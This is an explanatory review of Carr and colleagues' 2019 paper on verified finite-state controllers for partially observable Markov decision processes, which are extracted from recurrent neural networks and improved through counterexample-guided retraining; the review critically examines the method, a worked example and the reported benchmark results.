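# Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks (Carr et al., IJCAI 2019)

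## What problem does the paper address?

*Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* is a paper by Steven Carr, Nils Jansen, Ralf Wimmer, Alexandru Serban, Bernd Becker and Ufuk Topcu. It appeared in the proceedings of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in August 2019. The authors train a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one input to the next, to choose actions for an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. They extract a simple controller from the network, check it exactly against a formal requirement, and use any failures to retrain the network.

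In *Planning under Uncertainty*, a talk at an AI safety event, Jansen (2020) illustrated the problem with a taxi that must reach a passenger, refuel on the way and avoid randomly moving pedestrians and cyclists, all with a restricted view. Jansen titled the talk "AI Safety via Formal Verification" and described the task as finding a provably correct neural network controller. The paper's guarantee is narrower, because Carr and colleagues verify the controller they extract and point out that the result need not carry over to the network.

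### Acting on partial information

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent whose actions have uncertain results. It is defined as M = (S, Act, P), where S is a set of states, Act is a finite set of actions, and P assigns a probability distribution over next states to each pair of state and action. In each state the agent picks an action, and the next state is drawn from the corresponding distribution. Carr and colleagues assume throughout that P is known.

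In an MDP the agent sees the state, but in a partially observable MDP (POMDP) it sees only an observation. A POMDP is a triple (M, Z, O), where M is the underlying MDP, Z is a finite set of observations, and O is a function that labels every state with one observation. States with the same label look identical to the agent. In the paper's navigation task, an agent and one moving obstacle share a square grid, and the agent sees whether each of its eight neighbouring cells is blocked or free, which gives 2⁸ = 256 possible observations. A grid with side c has c⁴ combinations of the two positions, so a 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 combinations but at most 256 observations.

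The agent can still estimate where it probably is by keeping a belief b, which gives each state a probability. After action a and observation o, the new probability of a state s′ is proportional to Σₛ b(s)·P(s,a)(s′) if s′ carries the label o, and zero otherwise. *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems* (Norman, Parker and Zou, 2015) uses the standard fact that a POMDP has the same optimal values as a fully observable MDP whose states are these beliefs. However, beliefs form a continuum, so the new MDP is infinite.

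A strategy for a POMDP must be observation-based, meaning that it gives a probability distribution over the agent's next action based only on the history of observations and actions. A memoryless strategy uses only the current observation, so it is a function from Z to distributions over Act.

An agent that forgets its earlier observations may reach its target less often, though randomizing its choices can partly make up for this. *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with three states that look alike, each offering "up" and "down". A strategy that remembers earlier observations reaches the target with certainty. Always going up reaches it with probability 2/3, because half of the runs through two of the states never arrive. If the agent instead goes up with probability p < 1 and down otherwise,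 those runs do reach the target, but the agent goes wrong in the third state with probability 1 − p. The total probability of reaching the target is then 2/3 + p/3, which approaches 1 as p does, but falls back to 2/3 at p = 1 itself.

A finite-state controller (FSC) represents a strategy with limited memory. A k-FSC is a tuple (N, n_I, γ, δ), where N is a set of k memory nodes and n_I is the starting node. The action mapping γ takes the current node and observation and returns a distribution over actions, and the memory update δ determines the next node. With k = 1, the controller is a memoryless strategy.

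When a controller fixes how actions are chosen in a POMDP, the result is a Markov chain, called the induced Markov chain. Its states are pairs of a POMDP state and a memory node of the controller, so a controller with k nodes can make the model up to k times as large. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the POMDP is in state s₁ and the controller is in node n₁. The controller picks action a₁ with probability 0.5, the action leads to s₂ with probability 0.6, and the controller stays in n₁ with probability 0.5. The chain therefore moves from (s₁, n₁) to (s₂, n₁) with probability 0.5 · 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.15. In the 2019 paper the memory update is deterministic, so the last factor would be 1 or 0.

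### From a formula to a requirement

Carr and colleagues write the agent's task in linear temporal logic (LTL), a language for statements about whole runs. LTL combines simple propositions about states with "and", "not" and the temporal operators next, always (□), eventually (◊) and until (U). The central formula of the navigation task is ¬X U A, "not X until A", where X marks a collision with an obstacle and A the goal. A run satisfies the formula if it reaches A without meeting X first, so an agent that avoids every obstacle but never reaches the goal still fails. What happens after A does not matter.

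A formula is true or false of a single run, but the agent's runs depend on chance, so a specification bounds the probability that the formula holds. For example, P≥0.9(¬X U A) requires a probability of at least 0.9 that the agent reaches the goal without crashing. A specification can also bound expected cost, for example by requiring that the agent take at most ten steps on average.

Most work on POMDPs rewards the agent for good behaviour, but Carr and colleagues argue that reward functions cannot express such tasks. *Qualitative Analysis of POMDPs with Temporal Logic Specifications for Robotics Applications* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and colleagues, 2014) makes the more limited point that discounted or finite-horizon rewards cannot express the order of events. This limited claim is safer, because a reward works well enough for "not X until A". If the agent receives a single reward of 1 for reaching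 A, the run ends at X, and there is no discounting, the expected reward equals the probability of success. The argument has more force for another of the paper's formulas, □◊A ∧ □◊B ∧ ¬◊X, which requires the agent to visit both A and B repeatedly while avoiding X. With a fixed reward for each visit, the agent could earn just as much by circling around A alone. This task also requires the agent to remember which place to visit next, in addition to using memory to tell apart states that look the same.

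### Hard to find, easy to check

The paper builds on the fact that finding a good strategy for a POMDP is very hard, even under severe restrictions, while checking a given strategy takes little computation.

| Task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find an optimal strategy, infinite or indefinite horizon | Undecidable |
| Find an optimal strategy, finite horizon | PSPACE-complete |
| Find a strategy with limited memory for an LTL formula | EXPTIME-complete |
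| Find the best deterministic memoryless strategy | NP-complete |
| Find the best randomised memoryless strategy | NP-hard, in PSPACE |
| Check one given finite-memory strategy | Polynomial time |

Carr and colleagues take the EXPTIME result from Chatterjee and colleagues' work on qualitative analysis, the problem of deciding whether a formula holds with probability 1. That result does not show how hard it is to meet a probability bound such as 0.9.

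The gap comes from the equations involved. Let xₛ be the probability of reaching A without meeting X from state s of the induced chain. It is 1 if s is in A, and 0 if s is in X or A cannot be reached from s. Otherwise, xₛ is the average of the next states' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. With a fixed strategy, these weights are known numbers, so the system is linear. For a general LTL formula, a model checker such as PRISM or Storm first combines the model with an automaton that tracks progress through the formula, then solves the same kind of reachability problem. Carr and colleagues say these methods can handle billions of states.

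When the strategy is not fixed, the weights are also unknown, so the equations contain products of unknowns. Worse, the same unknown appears in every state that shares an observation, so a choice that helps in one state can hurt in another. MDPs remain tractable because each state has its own choice.

*On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2011) shows that the difficulty persists even for controllers that ignore observations and draw every action from one fixed distribution π. From a graph with adjacency matrix G, the paper builds an MDP in which the discounted cost of π is πᵀ(G + I)π plus a constant. By an older theorem, the minimum of πᵀ(G + I)π is 1/α, where α is the size of the largest set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Finding the best π would therefore also give α, which is NP-hard to compute.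 Randomised memoryless strategies include these blind controllers as a special case, so they are at least as hard to optimise. The paper also shows that the problem is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a whole number, which nobody had shown to be in NP.

Jansen (2019) stated the practical conclusion in a slide title from the June talk *Planning under Partial Observability*, "Be Lazy: Guess a Policy and Verify!" (a policy is a strategy). If the check succeeds, the guarantee holds regardless of where the guess came from, but a satisfactory strategy may still exist even if no guess ever succeeds. Carr and colleagues address the two remaining questions of how to make a good first guess and how to improve it after a failed check.

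### What researchers could do in 2019

Most POMDP solvers of the time avoided the full belief space by sampling. Point-based methods compute values at a selection of beliefs, and Monte Carlo methods simulate possible futures. These methods scaled better than exact ones, but Carr and colleagues note that none gave guarantees for temporal logic specifications.

PRISM-POMDP, the prototype tool of Norman and colleagues, lays a finite grid of points over the belief space, solves the problem there, and returns lower and upper bounds on the true optimum. If the bounds are too far apart, the user refines the grid. When Junges and colleagues ran the tool on a 17-state gridworld, it took 1,038 seconds to bound the minimal expected cost between 3.97 and 4.13. On a network model with 2,729 states, it hit their half-hour limit. *Motion Planning under Partial Observability using Game-Based Abstraction*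 (Winterer, Junges and colleagues) reports that the tool can handle up to 30,000 states for reachability questions, so the number of states alone is a poor guide to how hard a POMDP is.

An earlier method by Winterer and colleagues merges all states that look alike and lets an imaginary opponent decide which of them the agent is really in. A strategy that is safe against this opponent is also safe in the POMDP. But the opponent can make moves that the real environment cannot, so the method may miss strategies that would have worked.

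The closest existing method with guarantees was that of Junges and colleagues, who turn every open choice in a k-FSC into a parameter. The POMDP and all its possible k-node controllers then form a single Markov chain whose transition probabilities are expressions such as 0.6·p·q, and a numerical solver searches for parameter values that meet the specification. On the 17-state grid, they proved that no memoryless controller brings the expected cost below 5, while two memory nodes were enough for 4.15. But the method scales poorly with memory. Going from one node to eight raised the number of parameters from 3 to 255. For the 4.15 target, one of their two solvers took 11 seconds with two nodes and 700 seconds with eight, and the other ran out of time. Carr and colleagues add that handling temporal logic this way requires combining the POMDP with an automaton for the formula, which can make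 the model much larger.

Recurrent neural networks can give a strategy memory without constructing the belief space. Carr and colleagues credit Wierstra and co-authors (2007) with first using one to learn POMDP strategies. That network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), which can retain information over many steps. In 2015 Hausknecht and Stone added an LSTM cell to deep Q-learning, a method that had been used to train networks to play video games from screen images. These recurrent networks performed well on many tasks, but the strategies they learned came without formal guarantees.

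The most direct forerunner of the 2019 paper was a 2018 study in which Carr and colleagues turned the planning problem into a game and derived strategies from how a person played it. The player steered an agent through random grids, seeing the cells around the agent and a map of the landmarks and the goal, but the map did not show the agent's position. The researchers counted how often the player chose each action at each observation, converted the counts into a memoryless randomised strategy, and checked the induced Markov chain with PRISM. When the check failed, they restarted the game from critical states, where the strategy did badly, to collect more data there.

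On a 4 × 4 grid, this approach raised the probability of a safe arrival from 0.129 to 0.799 in three rounds. A fourth round added nothing, so a requirement of 90% would have remained unmet. The result could only be compared with the optimum for an agent that sees everything. That optimum was 1, so the comparison couldn't show whether a better memoryless strategy existed. The approach handled a 10 × 10 grid with 44,794 states in 1,668 seconds, while PRISM-POMDP ran out of memory at 6 × 6 but was much faster on the smallest grids. The 2019 paper replaces the player with a recurrent neural network.

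## How does the method train, check and improve a strategy?

Carr and colleagues repeat the loop of training, extraction, checking and retraining until the strategy meets the specification, the loop reaches a set number of rounds, or a round brings less progress than a threshold the user chooses. If the strategy is still not good enough, they design a memory for the controller by hand and run the loop again on a larger model.

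### Training on runs with a full view

Step 1 relies on MDPs being much easier to solve than POMDPs. Carr and colleagues first solve the underlying MDP, which gives a strategy that meets the specification when the agent can see the state. The real agent cannot see the state, so it cannot follow this strategy, but the researchers can use the strategy to generate training data. They start runs from states drawn uniformly from the whole model, follow the strategy for a limited number of steps, and replace each state on the path with its observation. The resulting sequences pair the observations the real agent would receive with actions chosen using the full state.

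The strategy network is an LSTM followed by a softmax layer that outputs a probability for each action. Training minimises the cross-entropy, which is the average over all steps of the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the teacher's action. It is lowest when the network's probabilities match how often the teacher took each action after the same history.

*Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2021) gives a small example with three states that all look blue. The teacher goes up first in two of the three training sequences and down first in the third. In one of the sequences that begin with "up", the agent sees blue again and the teacher then goes down. A network fitted to this data learns to respond to blue differently depending on what came before. It goes up with probability 0.67 when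 it first sees blue, but always goes down after "blue, up, blue".

The teacher already sees the state, so it never needs to look for information, and actions that only reveal information do not appear in the training data. Carr and colleagues attribute their weak results on RockSample, a benchmark in which a rover has to inspect rocks, to this limitation. In 2021 they called this kind of teacher "necessarily suboptimal" and defended it as a simple source of a good first guess.

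Solving the underlying MDP slows the procedure down for models with more than 100,000 states. For these models, Carr and colleagues sample from a smaller model with the same observations and actions, such as a smaller grid whose obstacle moves in the same way. This works because the network's input is what the agent sees around it, which does not depend on the size of the grid.

### Extracting a strategy and checking it

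In step 2, the researchers query the network for each possible observation and record the action probabilities it returns. The resulting table, which has one row per observation and at most 256 rows in the navigation task, is the memoryless strategy. The network may return different outputs for the same input. The researchers use the first output, although they could also average several.

The table loses what the LSTM learned about histories. In the blue example, it has one row for blue, so the strategy cannot go up on the first visit and down on the second. For a strategy without history, the best fit to the training data is the frequency of the teacher's actions at each observation. In their 2018 study, Carr and colleagues computed such frequencies directly from a person's moves and pooled observations that called for similar reactions. The 2019 network receives each observation as a separate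 symbol (a one-hot code), so its input does not show when two observations differ in only one cell. It is unclear how much the network adds to plain counting once the researchers have reduced it to a table.

In step 3, they apply the table to the POMDP and check the induced Markov chain, using PRISM for temporal logic and Storm for expected costs. The model checker computes the success probability from every state, so a single run shows whether the strategy meets the specification and provides the information needed to locate the problem if it doesn't. Model checking is also quick. For a later version of the method on a 5 × 5 grid, Carr and colleagues reported that it took about 2 of the 312 seconds in total, while training took 206.

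### Finding the critical states and decisions

If the check fails, step 4 marks the critical states, which are those from which the strategy does too badly. Carr and colleagues define them for specifications of the form "at most λ", where the formula describes something undesirable. A state is critical if its probability of satisfying the formula exceeds a threshold λ′. For an "at least" specification, such as reaching the goal safely with probability at least 0.9, the critical states are those with a low probability. The threshold may depend on λ and on the state, but the paper gives no formula for it.

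A decision is an action that the strategy takes with positive probability at some observation. It is critical if it can lead to a critical state from at least one state with that observation. The paper calls the set of critical decisions a counterexample.

This is a looser notion of a counterexample than usual. In 2018 Carr and colleagues gave a common definition: a part of the model, ideally a minimal one, that violates the specification by itself and so proves that the strategy fails. The critical decisions in the 2019 paper only show where to look for problems, and they can exist even when the strategy meets the specification. The 2019 definition also ignores how likely the bad outcome is, so an action that leads to a critical state once in a thousand times counts the same as one that always does.

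### Adjusting the choices with a linear program

Step 5 looks for better action probabilities at each observation z that has a critical decision. Let q(a) be the new probability of action a, and let p*(s′) be the success probability that the model checker has just computed for state s′. For every state s with observation z, the new value is

pₛ = Σₐ q(a) · Σₛ′ P(s,a)(s′) · p*(s′).

The paper's equation 1 chooses q so that the smallest of these values is as large as possible. Written as a linear program, it becomes:

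- maximise t
- subject to t ≤ pₛ for every state s with observation z
- with q(a) ≥ 0 for every action and Σₐ q(a) = 1.

With four actions, the only unknowns are the four action probabilities and t. The program is linear because it holds the successor values p* fixed, although in the full problem they would change with the strategy. Fixing them makes the step easy to solve, but its prediction may be wrong if the new choices change what happens later in the run.

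The program amounts to a small game in which the agent picks an action and an opponent picks which state the agent is in, from among those that look the same. It therefore protects the agent against the worst of these states, even if the agent is rarely in it.

The printed equation does not quite match the text around it. It maximises the smallest value, which suits "at least" specifications, including the navigation task. But the text assumes "at most" specifications, for which the program must minimise the largest value. The equation also takes the minimum over all states, although the constraint defines pₛ only for states that share the observation. The text describes the aim as minimising the number of different critical actions, but the equation has no term for that number.

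The March 2019 preprint of *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* also includes a passage, omitted from the published version, that treats an objective value of zero as a sign of success because no choices then conflict with the observations. Under the printed equation, however, zero would mean that the agent has no chance of success from the worst state. The passage would make sense if the objective counted conflicting choices, so it may be left over from an earlier formulation.

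Carr and colleagues use the solution of the linear program to generate new paths from the critical states, rather than directly as the next strategy. They convert these paths into observation-action sequences, retrain the network and extract a new table. In 2021 they wrote that the linear program's local change "does not solve the overall problem" but is likely to produce better training data. The linear program may not be essential, since Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) left it out in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* and ran a full-view teacher from the critical states instead.

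### An invented example

This invented example shows how the linear program can change a strategy. States s₁ and s₂ produce the same observation. Going left reaches the goal from s₁ and crashes from s₂, and going right does the reverse. The run enters s₁ with probability 0.8 and s₂ with probability 0.2, and the specification requires success with probability at least 0.9.

A memoryless strategy here is determined by the probability q of going left. It succeeds with probability 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q. If the network's table gives q = 0.9, the model checker computes 0.74 and the check fails. The agent succeeds with probability 0.9 from s₁ but only 0.1 from s₂. Both actions are critical decisions, since each can lead to a crash from one of the two states.

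The goal has value 1 and a crash has value 0, so the linear program maximises t subject to t ≤ q and t ≤ 1 − q. The solution is q = 0.5. This raises the worst state's success probability from 0.1 to 0.5 but lowers the overall success probability from 0.74 to 0.5, because the program does not account for the agent being in s₁ four times as often as in s₂. The next check would reveal the drop, and the user could then keep the earlier strategy.

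No memoryless strategy can meet the target, since the best one, always going left, succeeds with probability only 0.8. Suppose the agent sees red just before it enters s₁ and green just before it enters s₂. A controller with two memory nodes can then stay in its first node after red and switch to the second after green. It always succeeds by going left in the first node and right in the second.

| Strategy | Success from s₁ | Success from s₂ | Overall |
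|---|---|---|---|
| Left with probability 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 |
| Solution of the linear program | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Two memory nodes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An older method avoids this kind of loss. Poupart and Boutilier, in *Bounded Finite State Controllers*, also solve a linear program with fixed successor values, but they maximise the smallest improvement ε, where the new value of every state must be at least its old value plus ε. Leaving the strategy unchanged gives ε = 0, so the maximum is never negative and no state gets worse. In the example, the constraints are 0.9 + ε ≤ q and 0.1 + ε ≤ 1 − q. Adding them gives ε ≤ 0, so the strategy stays at q = 0.9 and keeps its value of 0.74. However, the rule also prevents the move to "always left", which would raise the overall value but lower the value of s₂. When their method gets stuck in this way, Poupart and Boutilier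 add one or a few memory nodes.

Randomising hurts in the invented example because the choice is final. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, by Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, describes a case where it helps. Again two states look alike and need opposite actions, but the right action earns a reward R and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong one loses R and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that always takes the same action earns R at most once and then loses R at every step. An agent that chooses at random with equal probability averages zero reward. An agent that alternates between the actions loses R at most once and then earns R at every step, but it has to remember which action comes next. As R increases, the gap between the best memoryless strategy and the best strategy for an agent that can see the state grows without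 limit.

### Designing the memory by hand

Step 6 gives the strategy memory without changing the rest of the method. The number of memory nodes and the memory-update rule δ are first set by hand. The POMDP and the controller are then combined into their product, a larger POMDP in which each state pairs an original state with a memory node. The product's transitions include the update rule, but the strategy still has to choose the actions. A memoryless strategy for the product bases this choice on the current observation and memory node, as the action rule of a k-FSC does.

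Carr and colleagues can therefore run the same loop on the product. The training sequences now include the memory node next to each observation, and they query the network for every pair of observation and node. With k nodes and 256 observations, the table has up to 256 × k rows. Training fills in the table but does not change the update rule.

The final controller does not use the LSTM's memory. That memory can influence training, but people design the controller's nodes and the rule for moving between them. In 2020, Carr and colleagues described the memory of the 2019 controllers as "handcrafted based on knowledge about the particular application" and introduced a way to extract memory from the network automatically.

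In the invented example, a network trained on sequences that include the colours could learn to go left after red and right after green. If the researchers query it with only the shared observation, they lose this knowledge unless they store the colour in a memory node. The paper's own example of an update rule is to move to the next node when an observation repeats. That could help an agent detect that it is walking in circles, but no observation repeats here, so a two-node controller with that rule would stay in its first node and do no better than a memoryless strategy.

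The rule also conflicts with the formal definition of an update rule, which may depend only on the current node, observation and action. The controller can't tell whether an observation has occurred before without a record of earlier observations. The implementation seems to have stored something extra, judging by the published model sizes. The navigation model for a 4 × 4 grid has 1,088 states without memory and 13,373 with a 2-FSC, about twelve times as many, although two nodes should at most double the number. The size does roughly double from two nodes to four and from four to eight. The paper does not explain the initial twelvefold increase.

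Some specifications, such as visiting A and B repeatedly, need memory of their own. Carr and colleagues say they choose this memory to fit the formula, but they do not give their rules for choosing it.

### What the guarantee covers

The method is sound because its guarantee comes from the model check alone. A poor teacher, training data from a smaller grid or a harmful step of the linear program can make a good strategy harder to find, but none of them can make a bad one pass the check.

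The guarantee applies to the extracted strategy, not to the network. The network can react to the whole history, while the extracted strategy uses only the current observation and, at most, a memory node. In the invented example, a network that had learned what the colours mean would do better than the table extracted from it. Another network could do worse than its table, and the check would not reveal either difference. Anyone who relies on the guarantee therefore has to run the extracted controller instead of the network.

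The guarantee also depends on the model being right. If the run in the example actually entered s₁ with probability 0.6 instead of 0.8, going left with probability 0.9 would succeed with probability 0.58 instead of the verified 0.74. The model checker cannot detect such an error, because it takes the transition probabilities as given.

The method is also incomplete, meaning it can miss a strategy that exists. Carr and colleagues regard this as unavoidable because the problem is undecidable. Step 1 catches some impossible tasks, since if no strategy meets the specification with a full view of the state, none can with a restricted view. But a task can pass this test and still be impossible for an agent with a restricted view. In the example, an agent with a full view always succeeds, so the target of 0.9 passes the test, but if the strategy has no memory, the loop could run forever without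 getting above 0.8.

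## What did the experiments show?

In *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Carr and colleagues tested the method on six grid-like problems. To see how good a strategy the method could find, they left the bound in the specification open and ran ten rounds of the loop each time, rather than stopping at a target such as 0.9. They reported the resulting success probability, expected cost or expected reward. They trained the networks with Keras, a deep learning library, and checked the strategies with PRISM and Storm. Each run was limited to 12 GB of memory and 100,000 seconds (about 28 hours).

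Carr et al. compared the method with PRISM-POMDP on most problems and with SolvePOMDP, a point-based solver, on those that involve only costs or rewards. They call the second solver SolvePOMDP in the text but "pomdpSolve" in the results table. The names almost certainly refer to the same program, since Carr and colleagues published the same values with nearly identical run times under the name SolvePOMDP in 2020.

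Both competing methods are designed to approximate the best value any strategy could achieve, so their results also show how close the new method came to the optimum. When a competing method returned only a range, Carr and colleagues reported the worse end, so the true optimum may be better than the reported value.

### The six problems

The number after a problem's name sets its size, which for most problems is the side of the grid.

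- Navigation: the agent must reach a goal without hitting fixed obstacles or a single obstacle that moves at random.
- Delivery: the agent carries an object from A to B in as few steps as possible, with no obstacles.
- Slippery: the agent goes back and forth between A and B while avoiding fixed obstacles, but slips to either side with probability 0.1 each.
- Maze: the agent starts at a random place, detects only the walls next to it and must find the goal quickly. Larger mazes have longer corridors, whose cells look alike.
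- Grid: the agent starts in a random cell and learns where it is only when it reaches the goal in the corner.
- RockSample: a rover looks for valuable rocks with an unreliable sensor. RockSample[7,8] has a 7 × 7 grid and eight rocks.

The first three problems have up to 256 observations, while Maze has seven, and Grid and RockSample have two each. An agent that sees so little needs memory, so Carr and colleagues used c + 1 memory nodes for Maze(c), c − 1 for Grid(c) and one per rock for RockSample.

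### Results against the rival solvers

The table shows selected results and, in brackets, run times in seconds. The results are the probability of success for Navigation and Slippery, the expected number of steps for Maze and Grid, and the expected reward for RockSample.

| Problem | Better if | 2019 method | PRISM-POMDP | SolvePOMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation(4), no memory | higher | 0.82 (23) | 0.93 (1,035) | not run |
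| Navigation(4), 4 nodes | higher | 0.92 (59) | 0.93 (1,035) | not run |
| Navigation(30), no memory | higher | 0.95 (25,191) | out of memory | not run |
| Slippery(4), 2 nodes | higher | 0.78 (68) | 0.90 (5) | not run |
| Maze(4), 5 nodes | lower | 11.53 (58) | 8.58 (543) | 8.58 (7) |
| Maze(5), 6 nodes | lower | 14.40 (68) | 13.00 (4,111) | 12.04 (132) |
| Grid(5), 4 nodes | lower | 6.62 (91) | out of memory | 5.42 (2) |
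| RockSample[7,8], 8 nodes | higher | 20.32 (861) | not run | 21.64 (20,458) |

The method did best on Navigation(4), where two memory nodes raised the success probability from 0.82 to 0.91, four raised it to 0.92, and eight raised it no further. With four nodes, the method came close to PRISM-POMDP's 0.93 in about a seventeenth of the time.

On Navigation(10), the success probability rose from 0.79 without memory to 0.83 with a two-node controller and 0.85 with four nodes, but fell to 0.81 with eight. An eight-node controller can do anything a four-node one can by ignoring the extra nodes, so the drop must come from training. Carr and colleagues note that larger controllers may need more training data. In 2021 they reprinted the eight-node result as 0.83, with the run time that the 2019 table gives for four nodes, so one of the tables probably contains a copying error.

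The largest model the method solved was Navigation(30), with 4,045,840 states. The memoryless strategy reached the goal safely with probability 0.95, although its training data came from a 10 × 10 grid. Without memory, the success probability was 0.79 on the 10 × 10 grid but at least 0.91 on the three larger ones. Larger grids may be easier in one respect, because a single moving obstacle gets in the way less often.

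The 0.95 is hard to judge because PRISM-POMDP ran out of memory on every Navigation grid larger than 4 × 4. The optimum for an agent that sees everything would have given an upper limit, but Carr and colleagues do not report it, even for the smaller grids where they had to compute it anyway. Junges and colleagues had reported it for each of their benchmarks. They had also run SolvePOMDP on problems that ask for a high probability of reaching a goal safely, so Carr and colleagues could have used that solver as a second comparison on Navigation.

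Navigation(40) exceeded the time limit. In 2021, Carr and colleagues explained that most of the time went into building and checking the induced Markov chain. The time needed for the check is therefore no longer negligible for very large models.

The method performed well on Delivery, needing 6.02 and 8.11 steps on the two smaller grids, where PRISM-POMDP found optima of 6 and 8. On Delivery(10), the method needed 18.13 steps and PRISM-POMDP ran out of memory. The two known optima fit the formula 2(c − 1) for Delivery(c), which would give 18 for Delivery(10).

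The method did clearly worse than PRISM-POMDP on Slippery(4), with a success probability of 0.78 against 0.90 and a run time 13 times as long. It came closer on Slippery(5), reaching 0.89 against 0.93 in about the same time. It reached 0.98 and 0.99 on the 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 versions, which PRISM-POMDP could not solve.

Carr and colleagues' method handled larger Maze and Grid problems than both rivals, so their claim that it "compares favorably" is true of size. But SolvePOMDP found a better strategy on every instance it solved, and was faster on all of these except Maze(5) and Maze(6). The new method's strategies took about 34% more steps on Maze(4) and 22% more on Grid(5). On Maze(10), where both rivals ran out of memory, its strategy took 100.21 steps on average, compared with 23.02 for a controller that the researchers extracted in 2020.

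The paper cites the parameter-synthesis method of Junges and colleagues but does not compare against it. That method took 7.4 seconds to find a two-node controller for Grid(4) with an expected cost of at most 4.15. Carr and colleagues' method took 80 seconds to find a three-node controller with an expected cost of 4.32. The two papers used different machines, but the problem appears to be the same, since PRISM-POMDP gave 4.13 after slightly more than 1,030 seconds in both. Carr and colleagues also did not compare against Monte Carlo methods, which they considered beyond the paper's scope.

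### Three orders of magnitude?

According to the abstract, the method improves on the state of the art by up to three orders of magnitude in both solving times and model sizes. The size claim holds for Navigation. Navigation(30) had about 3,700 times as many states as the largest version PRISM-POMDP solved, which had 1,088. It was about 1,600 times as large as even the similar 2,523-state grid that Carr and colleagues had solved with PRISM-POMDP in their 2018 study.

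The gains in size were much smaller elsewhere. The largest Slippery model in the results was 16 times the size of the largest one a competing method solved, and the ratio was 7.5 for Grid, 4 for Delivery and 1.4 for Maze. On RockSample, SolvePOMDP solved every instance that the new method did. Some of these ratios might have been higher if the researchers had tried larger versions.

The results do not support the claim about time. Among the instances that both the new method and a competing tool solved, the largest speed-up was on Maze(5), where the new method was about 60 times as fast as PRISM-POMDP. But the new method's strategy was worse than PRISM-POMDP's, and SolvePOMDP found a better strategy than both in twice the new method's time. The next largest speed-up was 46 times, for the memoryless strategy on Navigation(4), which succeeded with probability 0.82 instead of 0.93.

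On small instances, the competing tools were often faster, and by larger factors. PRISM-POMDP solved Maze(1) in 0.09 seconds, about 350 times as fast as the new method, and SolvePOMDP solved Grid(3) in 0.07 seconds, more than 550 times as fast. Part of the gap arises because the new method always ran ten rounds, while a user with a fixed target could stop earlier.

The figure of three orders of magnitude could come from counting a competing solver that ran out of memory as if it had run for the full 100,000 seconds. The new method took 34 seconds on Navigation(5), so this would make it about 2,900 times faster. But a run that ends because memory ran out does not show how long the solver would have taken with enough memory.

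The baseline solver, PRISM-POMDP, performed much worse in the 2019 paper than in the earlier study. In 2018 Carr and colleagues reported that it took 4.64 seconds on a 4 × 4 grid with one fixed and one moving obstacle, and 214 seconds on a 5 × 5 grid, on a machine with 4 GB of memory. In 2019 it took 1,035 seconds on Navigation(4) and exceeded 12 GB on Navigation(5). At the 2018 speed, it would have been faster than the new method on Navigation(4). The layouts or the solver's settings may have differed, but the 2019 paper does not discuss the change.

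### Why RockSample went badly

*Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2004) introduced RockSample as a model of a rover exploring for science. The rover knows where the rocks are but not which ones are good. It can check a rock from a distance before deciding whether to drive there and sample it. In the version described in *DESPOT* (2016), sampling earns 10 points for a good rock and loses 10 for a bad one, while moving and checking carry no penalty. The rover gets information about the rocks only by checking them.

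Carr and colleagues point out that their teacher, which sees the full state, never checks a rock. So the network gets no examples of the one action a real rover needs to tell the rocks apart.

The method's reported rewards were 2%, 4% and 6% below SolvePOMDP's on the three instances, in order of increasing size. It took 35 seconds on the smallest instance, compared with 0.43 for SolvePOMDP, but was 14 times as fast as SolvePOMDP on RockSample[5,5] and 24 times as fast on RockSample[7,8].

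The 2019 controllers must have checked some rocks, because they earned between 17.71 and 20.32. If half the rocks are good, sampling without checking earns nothing on average, which leaves only the 10 points for reaching the exit. In 2021 Carr and colleagues found that the best memoryless controller for RockSample[7,8] ignored the rocks, drove to the exit and earned 10.

The 2021 paper suggests how. For its RockSample results, which include the 2019 figures, the researchers forced the agent to check the nearest rock from time to time, a fix they called "far from optimal". The 2019 paper does not mention this fix.

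It is also unclear whether the reported rewards are discounted. As *Black-Box Policy Search with Probabilistic Programs* (2015) explains, researchers normally score RockSample with a discount, which penalises moving and checking by making later rewards count for less. The 2019 paper describes its rewards as undiscounted. Without a discount, a rover could check every rock from close up as many times as needed, sample only the good ones and then leave. With four rocks, each good with probability 1/2, it would earn 4 · ½ · 10 + 10 = 30 on average. SolvePOMDP's result for four rocks was 18.04, which suggests that it used a discount. If the new method's results are undiscounted, they are not comparable with SolvePOMDP's, and the true shortfall is much larger than 6%.

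### Did the counterexamples help?

Carr and colleagues plot the loop's progress on a 6 × 6 Navigation grid to show that the improvement step works. Over the ten rounds, the number of critical states falls as the success probability rises. In 2021 they published similar plots for Slippery and RockSample and reported little improvement after the eighth round.

The plot shows that the strategy improved. The fall in the number of critical states adds little further evidence, because a strategy that succeeds more often usually leaves fewer of them.

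The plot also cannot show why the strategy improved. In each round the network receives new data and more training, which might help wherever the data come from. To isolate the effect of the counterexamples, the researchers would have to retrain a second network on the same number of new sequences that start from randomly chosen states instead of critical ones. If that network improved just as fast, the search for critical states would be unnecessary. A third network, trained from the critical states but without the linear program, would show whether the linear program helps. The paper reports neither comparison.

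The paper also reports no repeated runs or measure of spread. Sampling the training data and the extraction both involve chance, so small differences, such as the drop from 0.85 to 0.81 on Navigation(10), could be accidental. The guarantee for each controller still holds, but it is unclear how often a single run would produce an equally good one. The longer 2021 paper also lacks repeated runs and a comparison with randomly chosen starting states.

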